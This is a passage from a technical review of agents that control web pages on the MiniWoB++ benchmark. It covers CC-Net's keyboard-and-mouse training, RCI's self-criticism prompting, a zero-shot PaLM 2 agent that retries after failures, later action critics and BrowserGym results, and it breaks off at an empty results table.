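The first results were poor. Shi and colleagues had 17 hours of human demonstrations, but according to *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers*, agents that only imitated these demonstrations solved just 5% more tasks than random actions did. OpenAI returned to the idea years later, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

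### Why researchers turned to page elements

Reinforcement learning requires occasional successes, but random actions on a web page almost never produce one. Liu and colleagues give the example of an Alaska Airlines flight-search form with more than 200 page elements, where a typical attempt takes at least 11 actions. They estimate that a random agent has a less than $10^{-20}$ chance of earning any reward.

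They made the problem smaller by limiting the agent to two actions, clicking a page element and typing into one a piece of text copied from the instruction. They also used each demonstration to work out a "workflow", such as:

1. Click an email title.
2. Click a "Forward" button.
3. Type an email address into a text box.
4. Click a "Send" button.

The workflow doesn't specify which email or which address. The agent tried actions that fit the workflow, and a neural network then learned from the attempts that earned a reward. On 11 of the harder tasks, this method beat ordinary imitation followed by reinforcement learning by an average of 42 percentage points. Both methods used the same network, the same element actions and ten demonstrations per task, so the gain came from the training method.

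But only 40 of the 80 tasks in the public version of MiniWoB were possible with the limited actions. For example, an agent that can type only text from the instruction can't enter the answer to an algebra problem.

### What CC-Net receives and does

DeepMind's researchers went back to the keyboard and mouse. At each step CC-Net receives an image of 165 by 220 pixels, the instruction, and the DOM as a list of elements with their text, position and state. It also receives a list of the texts that the task may require, such as a name to enter in a form. It then picks one of ten actions:

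- do nothing
- move the pointer
- click, double-click, press the mouse button or release it
- turn the mouse wheel up or down
- press a key, or a shortcut such as Ctrl+C
- type one of the supplied texts

The last action is a shortcut that people don't have, since it enters a whole text in one step.

To move the pointer, CC-Net chooses one of 51 columns and one of 51 rows, which gives 2,601 possible positions. It picks the column $x$ first and then a row $y$ that suits it:

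$$\pi(x, y \mid o) = \pi(x \mid o)\,\pi(y \mid x, o)$$

This matters when a page has more than one good place to click. Suppose it has two boxes to tick, one at the top left and one at the bottom right, and the network is equally likely to click either. If the network chose the column and the row independently, half its clicks would land in the empty corners.

The tiny page makes clicking much easier than on a normal screen. A random click on CC-Net's image hits a 40-by-20-pixel button about once in 45 tries. MiniWoB pages have roughly 10 to 50 elements, so clicking a random element would do about as well or somewhat better. On a 1920-by-1080 desktop screen, the cells of a 51-by-51 grid would measure about 38 by 21 pixels, which is too coarse for small icons.

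CC-Net also has a vocabulary of only 370 words. It assigns every other word to one of 1,000 shared slots, so two unfamiliar words can be indistinguishable to the model. This is enough for MiniWoB++, where scripts generate most of the instructions, but CC-Net has no general knowledge of language to apply to new tasks.

### Training on demonstrations and rewards

DeepMind paid 77 people to do the tasks through the same interface in a sandboxed browser. The participants recorded over 2.4 million demonstrations in about 6,300 hours, an average of roughly 23,000 demonstrations and 60 hours per task. The researchers then removed the failed attempts, about 5% of the total.

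They trained CC-Net on imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time, with equal weight on each:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + L_{\text{reward}} \qquad L_{\text{imitation}} = -\log \pi(a_{\text{human}} \mid o)$$

The imitation loss falls when the network gives a higher probability to the action the person took. The reward loss makes the network more likely to choose actions that earned rewards in its own attempts. Imitation makes the network succeed often enough to earn the rewards that reinforcement learning needs.

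On the flight-booking task, which has more than 1.9 billion versions, imitation alone scored 0 on a scale where 100 is perfect, while imitation combined with reinforcement learning scored 87, the same as people. Shaw and colleagues later averaged the published scores over 59 of the tasks and got 38.7 for imitation alone, 96.3 for the combination and 94.3 for people. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations also did far worse than the combination.

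With a thousandth of the demonstrations, or about six hours' worth, CC-Net did no better than with reinforcement learning alone. It kept improving with more demonstrations, up to the full set. The researchers conclude that earlier work on keyboard and mouse control had mainly lacked data. Their experiment supports this for CC-Net, though a different network or training method might have needed less data.

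CC-Net's average score across all 104 tasks matched the human average, but it did not match people on every task. It scored zero on "simon-says", where the agent has to repeat a sequence of button presses, because it saw the page only about twice a second and often missed a press. It also scored zero on "terminal", which requires finding and deleting a file with typed commands, and the researchers couldn't say why. Many of the human participants needed training for that task. On "moving-items", CC-Net scored 88 and people scored 18, but network delays probably lowered the human score.

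With the same amount of practice on each task, one network trained on all 104 tasks also did much better than separate networks trained on one task each. Learning one task evidently helped CC-Net with others, although it had practised all of them. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so small differences between conditions don't mean much.

### Removing inputs and changing the actions

The researchers also removed parts of the system to measure how much each mattered. Removing the DOM cut performance by 75%, so although CC-Net used the same controls as a person, it depended heavily on text that a person never sees. Removing the image reduced performance less, even on tasks about shapes and lines, because MiniWoB++ also describes those shapes in the DOM.

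The 75% drop probably reflects CC-Net's training more than any limit of working from screenshots. Pix2Act, the screenshot-only agent from the previous section, scored 96.2 on the 59 tasks, almost the same as CC-Net with the DOM. Shaw and colleagues started from a model that had learned to predict a page's code from its screenshot. Without that pretraining, the imitation-only version's score fell from 66.5 to 17.1.

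Shaw and colleagues report that CC-Net's score dropped by only about 10% without the list of texts to type. It learned from the demonstrations to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the right box instead.

In another test, the researchers replaced the mouse and keyboard with element actions, and performance fell. The comparison wasn't fair, because element actions can't drag, highlight text or click a particular spot in a drawing, so some tasks became impossible. The demonstrations also consisted of mouse and keyboard actions, many of which had no equivalent in the new set. Training skipped those, but the researchers acknowledge that imitation still biased the agent towards methods that suited a mouse. The test shows that an agent does worse when its actions don't match its training data, but it doesn't establish which kind of action is easier to learn.

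Adding element actions to the original ten actions did not improve the agent's performance. This is a fairer test, but the paper reports it in one sentence and gives no figures.

### The case for a human-like interface

*A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* gives three reasons for using the mouse and keyboard. Recordings of people can be used directly for training, because people and the agent use the same actions. The agent can also do things that actions on page elements don't allow, such as dragging. Finally, the researchers expect the skill to carry over to programs that have no compact DOM, including programs outside the browser.

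The data was hard to reuse elsewhere, which supports the first reason. Shaw and colleagues converted CC-Net's demonstrations for Pix2Act, which also used a mouse and keyboard but controlled the browser through different software. They lost 19% of the successful demonstrations in the conversion. They also had to leave out 45 of the 104 tasks, many because the new software couldn't reproduce what people had done.

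The second reason is sound for MiniWoB++, where many tasks need dragging or an exact position. How much it matters in everyday use depends on the work, since dragging is common in drawing programs but rare in web forms.

The third is only a hypothesis in the CC-Net paper. Every task ran in a browser, and CC-Net lost most of its ability without the DOM, which many other programs don't have. Pix2Act makes the idea more plausible because it reached a similar score from pixels alone, though on the same kind of small web page.

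Shaw and colleagues add that even when an agent can read a page's code, the code sometimes doesn't match what appears on the screen. But they accept that text has the advantage of letting an agent draw on what a language model already knows. They also warn that agents with a human-like interface may be better at solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and at carrying out spam or fraud that is hard to detect.

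### The cost, and tasks outside the training set

Sixty hours of demonstrations is a lot for a task that takes a person about ten seconds. The researchers reply that it's a one-time cost, and that developing methods that need less data could easily cost more. This is reasonable if the skill carries over to new tasks, but the approach would be impractical for general computer use if each new task needed its own 23,000 demonstrations.

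CC-Net provides no direct evidence either way, because the researchers never tested it on a task they had left out of training. They argue that it couldn't have memorised the answers, since the possible versions of the tasks far outnumber the demonstrations. That shows it can handle new versions of a familiar task, such as booking a flight to a different city, but an unfamiliar kind of task is a harder test.

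Shaw and colleagues ran such a test with Pix2Act, trained by imitation only. They excluded nine tasks from training, all similar to the remaining ones. The average score on these nine was 28.3, compared with 65.5 when training included them. Without earlier training on screenshots and page code, the score was 7.6, so most of the model's limited ability to generalise came from that earlier training.

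General training on text can also reduce the number of demonstrations an agent needs. Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned T5, a three-billion-parameter language model, on 12,000 demonstrations. The resulting agent, WebN-T5, succeeded 51.8% of the time on 48 tasks, about 16 points above CC-Net trained by imitation alone. WebN-T5 also read HTML and used element actions, which may explain part of its lead, but the same network without the general training reached only 11.1%.

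More demonstrations still helped a later model, HTML-T5. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* (2023) reports that the model scored 67.1% with 12,000 demonstrations and 85.6% with 347,000, on a slightly larger set of 56 tasks.

Researchers now also use these tasks to test models that haven't been trained on them, as *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) does. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), the open model Qwen3.6-27B, with no tuning for the benchmark, already scored at or near the maximum in many of the task categories, using an accessibility tree and no screenshots. Some longer tasks were still difficult. On "social-media-all", where the agent has to act on every matching post, it solved 6 of 25 at the first attempt, while CC-Net, which had been trained on that task, scored 75.

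## RCI: prompting a model to criticise and correct its own actions

CC-Net needed about 23,000 demonstrations per task. In March 2023, Kim and colleagues came close to its scores on about half of the same tasks by prompting GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, with a handful of demonstrations per task. Their method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), has the model find problems in its own output and then write a better version.

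One example of RCI uses a maths question. Valerie earns 5,000 dollars a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice as much as the two of them together. How much do all three earn a month in total? The model first answered 30,000 dollars, which is the mother's income alone. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and the model replied that the total should include everyone. When told to improve its answer, it gave the correct total of 45,000 dollars.

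### From a plan to an action

On computer tasks, the model revises its output in three steps, which Kim and colleagues call task grounding, state grounding and agent grounding. The MiniWoB++ task "terminal" illustrates their purposes. The page imitates a command line, and the agent must delete a file with a certain extension without knowing the file's name in advance. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a later agent, describes a version in which the file ends in ".gif".

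1. **Fit the action to the task.** The model writes a plan: type "ls" to list the files, type "rm" and the file's name to delete it, and press Enter after each command. It criticises the plan once and rewrites it. Before each action, it then proposes the next instruction that follows from the plan.
2. **Fit the action to the page.** The plan can't include the file's name, because the model wrote it before seeing the list. Once the page shows "script.zip" and "shark.gif", the model can change the general step to "rm shark.gif". The prompt for this is the start of a sentence, "Considering the output on the webpage, the specific instruction should be", which the model completes.
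3. **Fit the action to the permitted format.** The harness accepts only instructions that match certain text patterns. If an instruction doesn't match, the model gets a prompt about the mismatch and tries again, up to three times. If it still has no valid instruction, the run fails.

The model writes a criticism only in the first step. In the other two, it revises the instruction directly, which the researchers call "implicit" RCI. They found that one round of criticism was enough for most plans, and that revising an action more than once to fit the page made no difference.

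This revision takes many calls to the model. Deleting the file requires four actions (two commands and two presses of Enter). The plan, its criticism and the rewrite take three calls, and each action takes two to five more. The total is 11 to 23 calls, compared with four for an agent that calls the model once per action.

The second step sometimes corrected a bad plan. In one run the task was to click an "ok" button, but the plan began with typing irrelevant text. When the model considered the page, it skipped the typing and clicked the button. In another run it restored a full stop that it had dropped from an email.

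The same step could spoil a correct action. In one task, the model had to close a dialog box with the button labelled "x". It first chose the right button, then switched to "OK" after considering the page. Kim and colleagues turned the step off for this task, so a person had to notice the problem and adjust the method.

### The five permitted instructions

The prompt describes five instructions:

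- type some text
- press a key, such as Enter or Backspace
- choose an option from a list
- move the mouse pointer onto an element
- click an element

For the last three, the model gives an element's XPath, which is its address in the page's code, so the "mouse" clicks are clicks on page elements, such as the button whose text is "2".

These instructions are much broader than WebShop's two actions, because they work on any page whose HTML fits in the prompt. Typing is also freer than in CC-Net, because RCI's model writes the text itself. But RCI can't use a program that has no HTML. Kim and colleagues also left out tasks that need dragging or copying and pasting, though they expected instructions for these to be easy to add.

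RCI shows that a prompted model can handle a wide range of small web tasks without commands written for each kind of task, but it doesn't test whether such a model could find a button on a screen.

### Results on MiniWoB++

Kim and colleagues count 55 tasks, but their detailed results cover 54. GPT-3.5's average success rate across those 54 was 90.6%. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on some of the harder tasks, and using its scores for those tasks raises the average to 94.0%.

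The researchers report that RCI led the fine-tuned model WebN-T5 by 41 percentage points. Only CC-Net had a higher average than RCI, but it fell 6 points behind RCI without its list of texts to type. The researchers consider the comparison without the list fairer because their agent had no such list.

The choice of tasks helped RCI somewhat. The researchers started from the tasks that WebN-T5 had attempted and dropped five, including booking a flight and choosing a date, because the HTML was too long for the model. They then added some tasks on which CC-Net had done badly. On one of these, "terminal", RCI scored 100% and CC-Net scored zero, which alone shifts the difference between their averages by nearly two points.

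They also shortened some pages to fit the model's input limit. The social media tasks had only three to six posts, and three of the email tasks had three to six emails. RCI scored 100% on "social-media-all" and CC-Net scored 75%, but RCI's version of the page was shorter.

The reduction in demonstrations is much larger than any of these effects. Kim and colleagues calculate that RCI used 120 times fewer demonstrations than WebN-T5 and 11,000 times fewer than CC-Net. The second figure implies about two demonstrations per task, while Zheng and colleagues later counted an average of 1.32. Neither ratio accounts for GPT-3.5's earlier training on a great deal of text and in following instructions, which CC-Net lacked because it started from scratch.

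### How much the examples helped

On most of the computer tasks, RCI was few-shot rather than zero-shot, with separate examples for each task. Zheng and colleagues point out that the RCI agent used a fixed mapping from tasks to examples, even for tasks as similar as two versions of an email inbox. The agent's scores therefore measure how well a model can repeat a demonstrated procedure on a new version of a task, which is easier than working out the procedure from instructions.

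Some examples included explanations of things that a model might not guess. For a task with nested menus, Kim and colleagues added comments saying that a menu opens when the pointer hovers over it. They found that such explanations reduced the number of examples the model needed.

The "terminal" task also hints at what examples contribute. Li and colleagues left it out of their tests of an agent without demonstrations because, in an early trial, their model tried more sophisticated commands than the imitation console supports. One worked example with "ls" and "rm" shows the model which commands to use.

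### Removing steps and changing the model

Kim and colleagues tested what each of the three steps contributed by removing them one at a time on nine tasks, three at each of three levels of difficulty. Overall, the steps mattered about equally. Zheng and colleagues put the loss in performance at around 50%, whichever step is missing. On the easy tasks, removing the format step cut the success rate by 60%.

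This experiment shows that planning, considering the page and correcting the format all help, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the model criticising itself. When the researchers removed the first step, they took out the whole plan as well as the criticism of it, so the loss could come entirely from having no plan. In the format step, the harness checks the instruction and a prompt reports the mismatch, so the model doesn't have to notice its own mistake.

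The researchers also compared three of OpenAI's models: the original GPT-3, a version of InstructGPT and GPT-3.5. GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, did poorly. This somewhat supports the WebGPT team's belief that GPT-3 could not use their browser without further training, although the commands and tasks were different. Kim and colleagues suggest that more elaborate prompts might have helped, because GPT-3 seemed able to understand HTML and the format patterns. GPT-3 could also take in only about half as much text as the others, which left less room for the page and the examples.

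### Where the agent failed

RCI's lowest score was 20%, on a task where the agent must guess a number from 0 to 9 and the page responds to each guess. The model planned to try every number in order, which can take more than 50 actions, and it sometimes lost its place. In the paper's printed run, it left out the click that returns the cursor to the text box before the second guess.

The agent succeeded 56% of the time on tic-tac-toe. It failed to block an opponent who was one move from winning, and it pursued lines that the opponent had already blocked. It scored 58% on an autocomplete task, where it had to work out how many times to press the down arrow to reach a word with a particular ending. In another task, a pop-up window that no plan could anticipate interrupts a login. The second step was meant to handle such surprises, but the agent succeeded only 68% of the time.

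RCI scored 40% on counting shapes. The lack of a screenshot can't fully explain this score, because Zheng and colleagues later reached 90% on the same task, also with GPT-3.5 and HTML alone. The page's code describes the shapes, so a model can count them by reading it carefully. RCI also scored 100% on "grid-coordinate", another task that Li and colleagues class as needing a visual signal. Photographs and charts on real websites often have no such description in the code, so an agent that reads only HTML would struggle much more with them.

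### Two few-shot successors

In both the number-guessing and pop-up failures, the agent wrote a plan at the start and kept to it. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model revise the whole plan during a run. The model writes the plan as a short Python program, with a check after each stage. If a check fails, the model receives a report of its progress, rewrites the program and continues from the point it had reached.

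As expected, AdaPlanner's advantage over RCI came on the nine tasks where the page changes in response to the agent's actions. It succeeded 91.1% of the time on these tasks, compared with 81.6% for RCI. On the other 44 tasks, the two were within one percentage point of each other. AdaPlanner still relied on examples, 38 written by people and 21 collected from its own successful runs.

Synapse did not use self-correction. Zheng and colleagues first had the model reduce each page to the parts relevant to the task. This left room in the prompt for complete worked examples, which showed what the agent saw and did at every stage. RCI's examples consisted mainly of plans. With GPT-3.5 and the same five kinds of instruction as RCI, Synapse succeeded 99.2% of the time on 64 tasks.

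Sixteen of those tasks had no examples of their own, so Synapse used examples from similar tasks, and it solved nearly all of them. It also used more examples than RCI, averaging 3.45 per task, so the improvement could come from their number as well as their form. But GPT-3.5 could evidently do these tasks without criticising its own work if it had good enough examples.

### Self-criticism without outside feedback

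Kim and colleagues also tried RCI on eight sets of maths and common-sense questions. In the main version of this experiment, they compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as the two matched. Accuracy rose on all eight sets. When they ran the loop without the answer key, accuracy fell on seven of the eight, although two of the drops were smaller than two points.

| Accuracy | First answer | RCI with answer key | RCI without answer key |
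|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 78.0% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 94.5% | 97.6% | 86.6% |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.6% | 68.1% | 46.1% |

The paper reports both versions, and the researchers say that without the answer key the model tended to find fault with correct answers. But a user who already had the correct answers wouldn't need the model.

Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the test at Google DeepMind in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the researchers used the answer key, but fell to 38.1% after one round without it. With the key, the model never revised a correct answer, so its accuracy could not fall.

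It's easy to see how much this protection is worth. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose a model gets 75.8% right at first and, whenever the key shows it to be wrong, picks at random from the options it hasn't tried. After two more tries its accuracy would be

$$0.758 + 0.242 \times \left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.879$$

or 87.9%. Random guessing would therefore produce most of the apparent improvement.

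Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. A request to find problems encourages a model to change its answer whether or not the answer is wrong, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are often plausible. They also found that some reported gains came from useful instructions in the feedback prompt that could have gone in the first prompt. Something similar may be true of RCI's second step, which reminds the model to consider the page.

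The MiniWoB++ results don't depend on an answer key, since the agent doesn't use the task's reward to decide when to stop revising. But Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that those tests compare the complete agent with other systems, while the reasoning tests compare the model's revised answers with its first ones. An agent can outperform other systems even if its self-criticism adds little.

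Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct themselves on general tasks without outside help. Self-correction did work when models received reliable external feedback, such as the result of running code, or had been fine-tuned at large scale to correct themselves. RCI's format step fits this pattern, because the harness can check with certainty whether an instruction is valid.

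### What newer models can correct

Later experiments suggest that models can correct themselves more than they normally do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models tested corrected a mistake more readily when it came from someone else than when it was in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty answer often led the model to correct it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-correction methods helped with complex reasoning but brought reasoning models only limited gains while adding a lot of time. The gains may be limited because models that reason at length often begin a correction with a word like "Wait" unprompted.

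How much self-correction helps also depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, let five models revise their answers without feedback. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a whole formula is true. A solution can be hard to find but is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, and across the five models revision removed about two thirds of the errors.

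On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model's score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. In the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse than before. The strongest model in the study, Gemini Pro, improved on every test, but usually by only a point or two. Stav and colleagues suggest that such a model has less to correct or already checks its work while reasoning.

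When using a computer, a model can easily check whether the text in a form matches the text in its instructions, but it's harder to check whether a plan will work or whether a click will land on the right icon.

### Checking actions before a click

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested more than 13 families of image-reading models as judges of agents' behaviour and found a strong tendency to approve too much, the opposite of the error in RCI's reasoning tests. An agent that works from screenshots and relies on such a judge might carry on after a mistake.

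*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested critics that assess each action before the harness carries it out. Checking beforehand matters on a real computer because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The agents used coordinate clicks on web, phone and Windows tasks.

Prompted critics made little difference to success rates. When the open model Qwen3-VL-32B criticised its own actions, its average success rate rose from 31.0% to 32.5%. Gemini-3-Flash scored 41.4% without a critic and 41.2% or 39.9% with a prompted Qwen critic, depending on the critic's size. The critics tended to accept the agent's description of a click, such as "open the folder", and miss that the coordinates pointed somewhere else.

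Lee and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model as a critic on 52,000 examples. They hid the agent's description in some examples and marked each proposed click with a red cross so that the critic had to use what was on the screen. With this critic, Qwen3-VL-32B reached 38.3% and Gemini-3-Flash 50.4%.

Besides checking each click, the trained critic kept a running summary of what the agent had achieved. The summary helped more than the criticism. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on about 30% of the web tasks unaided, 35.1% with the criticism alone, 42.9% with the summary alone and 45.5% with both.

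## An agent without demonstrations: planning each screen and retrying after failure

RCI needed worked examples for each kind of task. In October 2023, Li and colleagues at Google presented an agent that works on the same small web pages without any examples. It runs on PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model, with one set of instructions for all tasks. When an attempt fails, the agent looks for its earliest mistake and starts the task again.

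### Three kinds of action

The model reads a shortened version of the page's HTML, in which each item has an identifier. One paragraph of the prompt explains the three actions it can take:

- "click id=6" clicks the item with that identifier.
- "enter "text" to id=10" types into a box. The harness carries this out as a click on the box followed by key presses.
- "press ARROWDOWN x 3" uses a special key. The model can also hold down Ctrl to select several items.

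The same paragraph contains a little advice about interfaces, such as using the arrow keys to move through a drop-down list and Enter to choose an item. The agent never needs to scroll, because the harness gives it the text of the whole page. It can't drag anything or click a particular spot in a drawing.

### Planning a whole screen at once

RCI writes a plan for the whole task before it has seen the later pages, then adapts each step with further calls to the model. Li's agent plans one screen at a time. The model lists every action it can carry out on the current screen, and the harness executes the list in order. For screen $s_i$,

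$$(a_i^0, \dots, a_i^k) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_i, \mathbf{a}_{i-1}, \dots, \mathbf{a}_0)$$

where $a_i^0, \dots, a_i^k$ are the actions for this screen and $\mathbf{a}_{i-1}, \dots, \mathbf{a}_0$ are the actions on earlier screens. The model no longer sees the earlier screens. It sees only short summaries, in its own words, of what each past action achieved.

On a login page, for example, the model can write the username, the password and the click on "Login" in a single reply. The prompt includes an instruction to open a menu in one plan and choose from it in the next. Sometimes the model omits the last action, such as pressing "Submit", so the harness keeps requesting plans until the model adds no more actions. If a plan contains an impossible action, the harness stops and treats the attempt as a failure.

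Planning by screen takes far fewer calls than planning each action separately. On a task with a long list of checkboxes, the 23 first attempts that succeeded took 24 planning calls, about one each. Planning each action separately would have taken 234, about ten each. On a set of forms with varying layouts, the number fell from 175 to 25. These figures don't include the calls that write the summaries.

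The method works less well on crowded pages. Li and colleagues ran 20 versions of each of the following:

| Page | Fewer than ten | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Checkboxes to tick | 100% | 90% |
| Social media posts shown | 80% | 40% |

A checkbox is one line of text, while each post has several buttons that look much like the buttons on other posts. RCI succeeded at this social media task on pages with only three to six posts. Li and colleagues didn't test an agent that plans one action at a time on the crowded pages, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from planning everything at once.

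### Finding the earliest mistake

After each failed attempt, the harness gives the model the type of failure: finishing with the wrong result, stopping too early, returning to an earlier screen, taking an action that changed nothing, or trying something invalid. The model then reviews its screens and actions and answers in a fixed form: "For action index=A, you should B."

An earlier method, Reflexion, adds such advice to the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found that even a strong model could ignore the advice and repeat its mistake. It could also go wrong before reaching the step the advice addressed, or switch back and forth between two wrong actions. They therefore had the harness apply the corrections.

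Suppose the task is to find the link for changing a delivery address. The page has three closed sections called Orders, Payments and Account, and the link is under Account.

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Correction after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open Orders | Click "Track order" | At step 2, click "Edit order" |
| 2 | Open Orders | Click "Edit order" | At step 1, open Payments |
| 3 | Open Payments | Click "Billing details" | At step 1, open Account |
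| 4 | Open Account | Click "Addresses" | None, the task is complete |

In the second attempt, the harness repeats step 1 and then clicks "Edit order" without querying the model again. When that fails too, the model identifies opening Orders as the mistake. The harness deletes the note about "Edit order" because it is useless once the agent opens a different section.

After the third attempt, step 1 has gone wrong twice, and the model might return to Orders. To prevent this, the harness removes the identifier of Orders from the page text. The word "Orders" is still there, but the model has no identifier to put after "click id=". If the model chose Orders anyway, the harness would ignore the choice and prompt it for a new plan.

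More formally, the harness keeps a correction $R_j$ and a set of disabled clicks $D_j$ for each step $j$. When the model replaces action $a_j$ with $a'_j$, the harness updates them as follows:

$$R_j \leftarrow (a_j, a'_j) \qquad R_k, D_k \leftarrow \varnothing \ \text{ for all } k > j$$

If $R_j$ already held a correction, the harness first adds the click that failed earlier to $D_j$. Each step has at most one correction, so the notes don't accumulate in the prompt across attempts.

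On five of the harder tasks, the agent did worse when either the managed notes or the removal of identifiers was left out. The removal works only for clicks. For typing and key presses, Li and colleagues tried telling the model which text or key to avoid, but saw no benefit. In rare cases the agent also got stuck in a loop, because correcting an early step had deleted its notes about later ones.

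The model ran at temperature 0, so it gave its most likely answer each time. A plain retry would mostly have repeated the same actions, so the gains from retrying must come from the feedback and the rules. It's harder to tell how much the model's own diagnosis contributes. In the address example, an agent that opened each section in turn would also reach the right one, even if it understood nothing about addresses. Li and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one that only tries whatever it hasn't tried yet.

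### Results by difficulty

The test covered 43 MiniWoB++ tasks with 25 versions of each. In the table below, the second and third rows include only the 16 and 11 tasks that all the compared systems had attempted.

| Type of task | First attempt | After retries | RCI | CC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 96.4% | 99.6% (three attempts) | 99.8% | – |
| Several actions on one screen | 95.3% | 97.3% (three attempts) | 96.1% | 95.1% |
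| Several screens | 73.5% | 87.3% (five attempts) | 85.8% | 97.2% |

On pages where everything is visible from the start, an agent without demonstrations did about as well as RCI did with them, and it usually succeeded on the first attempt. It had a perfect score on the first attempt in nine of the ten one-action tasks. In the other task, the agent must click a given type of page element, such as a "text" widget, and clicking a similar type, such as a text area, counts as a failure. One example would have made this clear, but the agent had to learn it by failing.

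Tasks with several screens were much harder. The agent's success rate at finding the right search result was 20% on the first attempt and 72% after five. On a task with nested menus, it rose from 36% to 76%. Retrying didn't help on every task. The success rate stayed at 88% on a task with collapsible sections and at 84% on one of the social media tasks.

After the agent's five attempts, CC-Net was still ten points ahead on these tasks, which is unsurprising because it was trained on millions of demonstrations of MiniWoB++ tasks. But training on demonstrations didn't guarantee a lead, since WebN-T5, the language model fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations, succeeded on 31.0% of the same tasks, less than half of PaLM 2's success rate on its first attempt.

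### Content hidden on the screen but present in the HTML

Li's agent has a hidden disadvantage in the comparison with RCI, because RCI could sometimes read text that wasn't on the screen yet. Li and colleagues found such text in five of the 13 tasks with several screens. In one, a post has a "more" button that opens further options, but the HTML lists those options before anyone presses it. In another, the agent has to find a link under one of several tabs, and the HTML already contains the text of the unopened tabs.

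A person would have to open the tabs one by one to find the link. An agent with the full HTML can find the link and go straight to it, so a search over several screens becomes a task on one screen. Li's harness withholds the hidden text until the agent takes the action that reveals it. Under this restriction, the agent succeeded in 44% and 32% of its first attempts on two versions of the tab task.

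The hidden text made earlier results easier to reach, but nobody knows by how much. Li and colleagues didn't run their own agent with the text left in. The 22-point gap between the agent's first attempts at one-screen and multi-screen tasks doesn't measure the effect either, since the tasks were different.

Using everything in a page's code is fair if the agent's user only wants the job done. But many real sites fetch the contents of a menu or tab only after a click, so an agent that relies on seeing them in advance may do worse there than its benchmark score suggests. Extra text can also mislead an agent. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) describes cases where the right item appears in the accessibility tree but the agent can't use it until it has scrolled down.

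### How far the agent was zero-shot

The agent's first attempts were zero-shot in the ordinary sense, because it had no worked examples and no extra training on these tasks. In the paper's task-by-task results, these attempts had an average success rate of 88.0% over all 43 tasks.

After up to five attempts the average is 94.5%, but retrying depends on two things that real tasks seldom offer. First, MiniWoB++ reports whether each attempt succeeded. A harness can detect an invalid action or an unchanged page on any website, but clicking the wrong link usually opens a normal page. Without the benchmark's signal, the model would have to detect the mistake itself, and the experiments on self-correction suggest that models often don't.

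The second is a reset. Before each new attempt, the page returned to its original state and the agent's earlier actions were undone. This is harmless when the agent is looking for a link, but an agent that has sent an email to the wrong person can't undo that before trying again. The 88.0% is closer to what a user could expect on these tasks.

The choice of tasks also helped. Li and colleagues left out tasks that need vision, such as counting shapes, and those where the text commands were insufficient, such as entering a date. They argue that even if a language model solved some of these tasks, its solution wouldn't generalise. That's a fair reason in a study of planning from text, but it means the averages describe tasks that suit a text-only agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks, such as booking a flight, were still a significant challenge without demonstrations.

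The reflection prompt also gives the model a small hint by including the name of the task, since a name like "use-autocomplete" partly reveals the intended method.

Li's agent discards its notes after each task, while *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, from October 2026, describes an agent that keeps them. After a failure, the model writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done and trains a small add-on to its weights on them. It reloads the add-on when a later task has a similar description. The method raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 38.8% to 55.8% on GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant tasks, and the paper also reports gains on MiniWoB++. The method still needs someone or something to confirm that the attempt failed. After the model trains on its failure at a task, its next attempt at that task is no longer zero-shot.

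### Newer models on MiniWoB++

Papers tested on different selections of tasks, which made their scores hard to compare. Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024), in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, introduced a common harness for MiniWoB++ and several other benchmarks. They ran six models on all 125 MiniWoB++ tasks, with five versions of each task and a limit of ten steps. The models read the pages as text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 69.8%, and GPT-4o scored 63.8%.

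These models are newer and stronger than PaLM 2 but score below its 88.0%, probably mainly because they were tested on the whole collection, including the kinds of task that Li and colleagues left out. The step limit may also matter. The task with many checkboxes takes about ten actions on average, so an agent that performs one action per step would run out of steps on the longer versions.

In August 2025, jaiswala ran newer models with BrowserGym's standard agent and contributed the results to its public leaderboard as *new-results*. The agent read an accessibility tree and clicked items by identifier. Its prompt included an example of the answer format but no demonstrations of the tasks. The same models also attempted WorkArena L2, a set of longer office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow.

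| Model | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena L2 |
|---|---|---|
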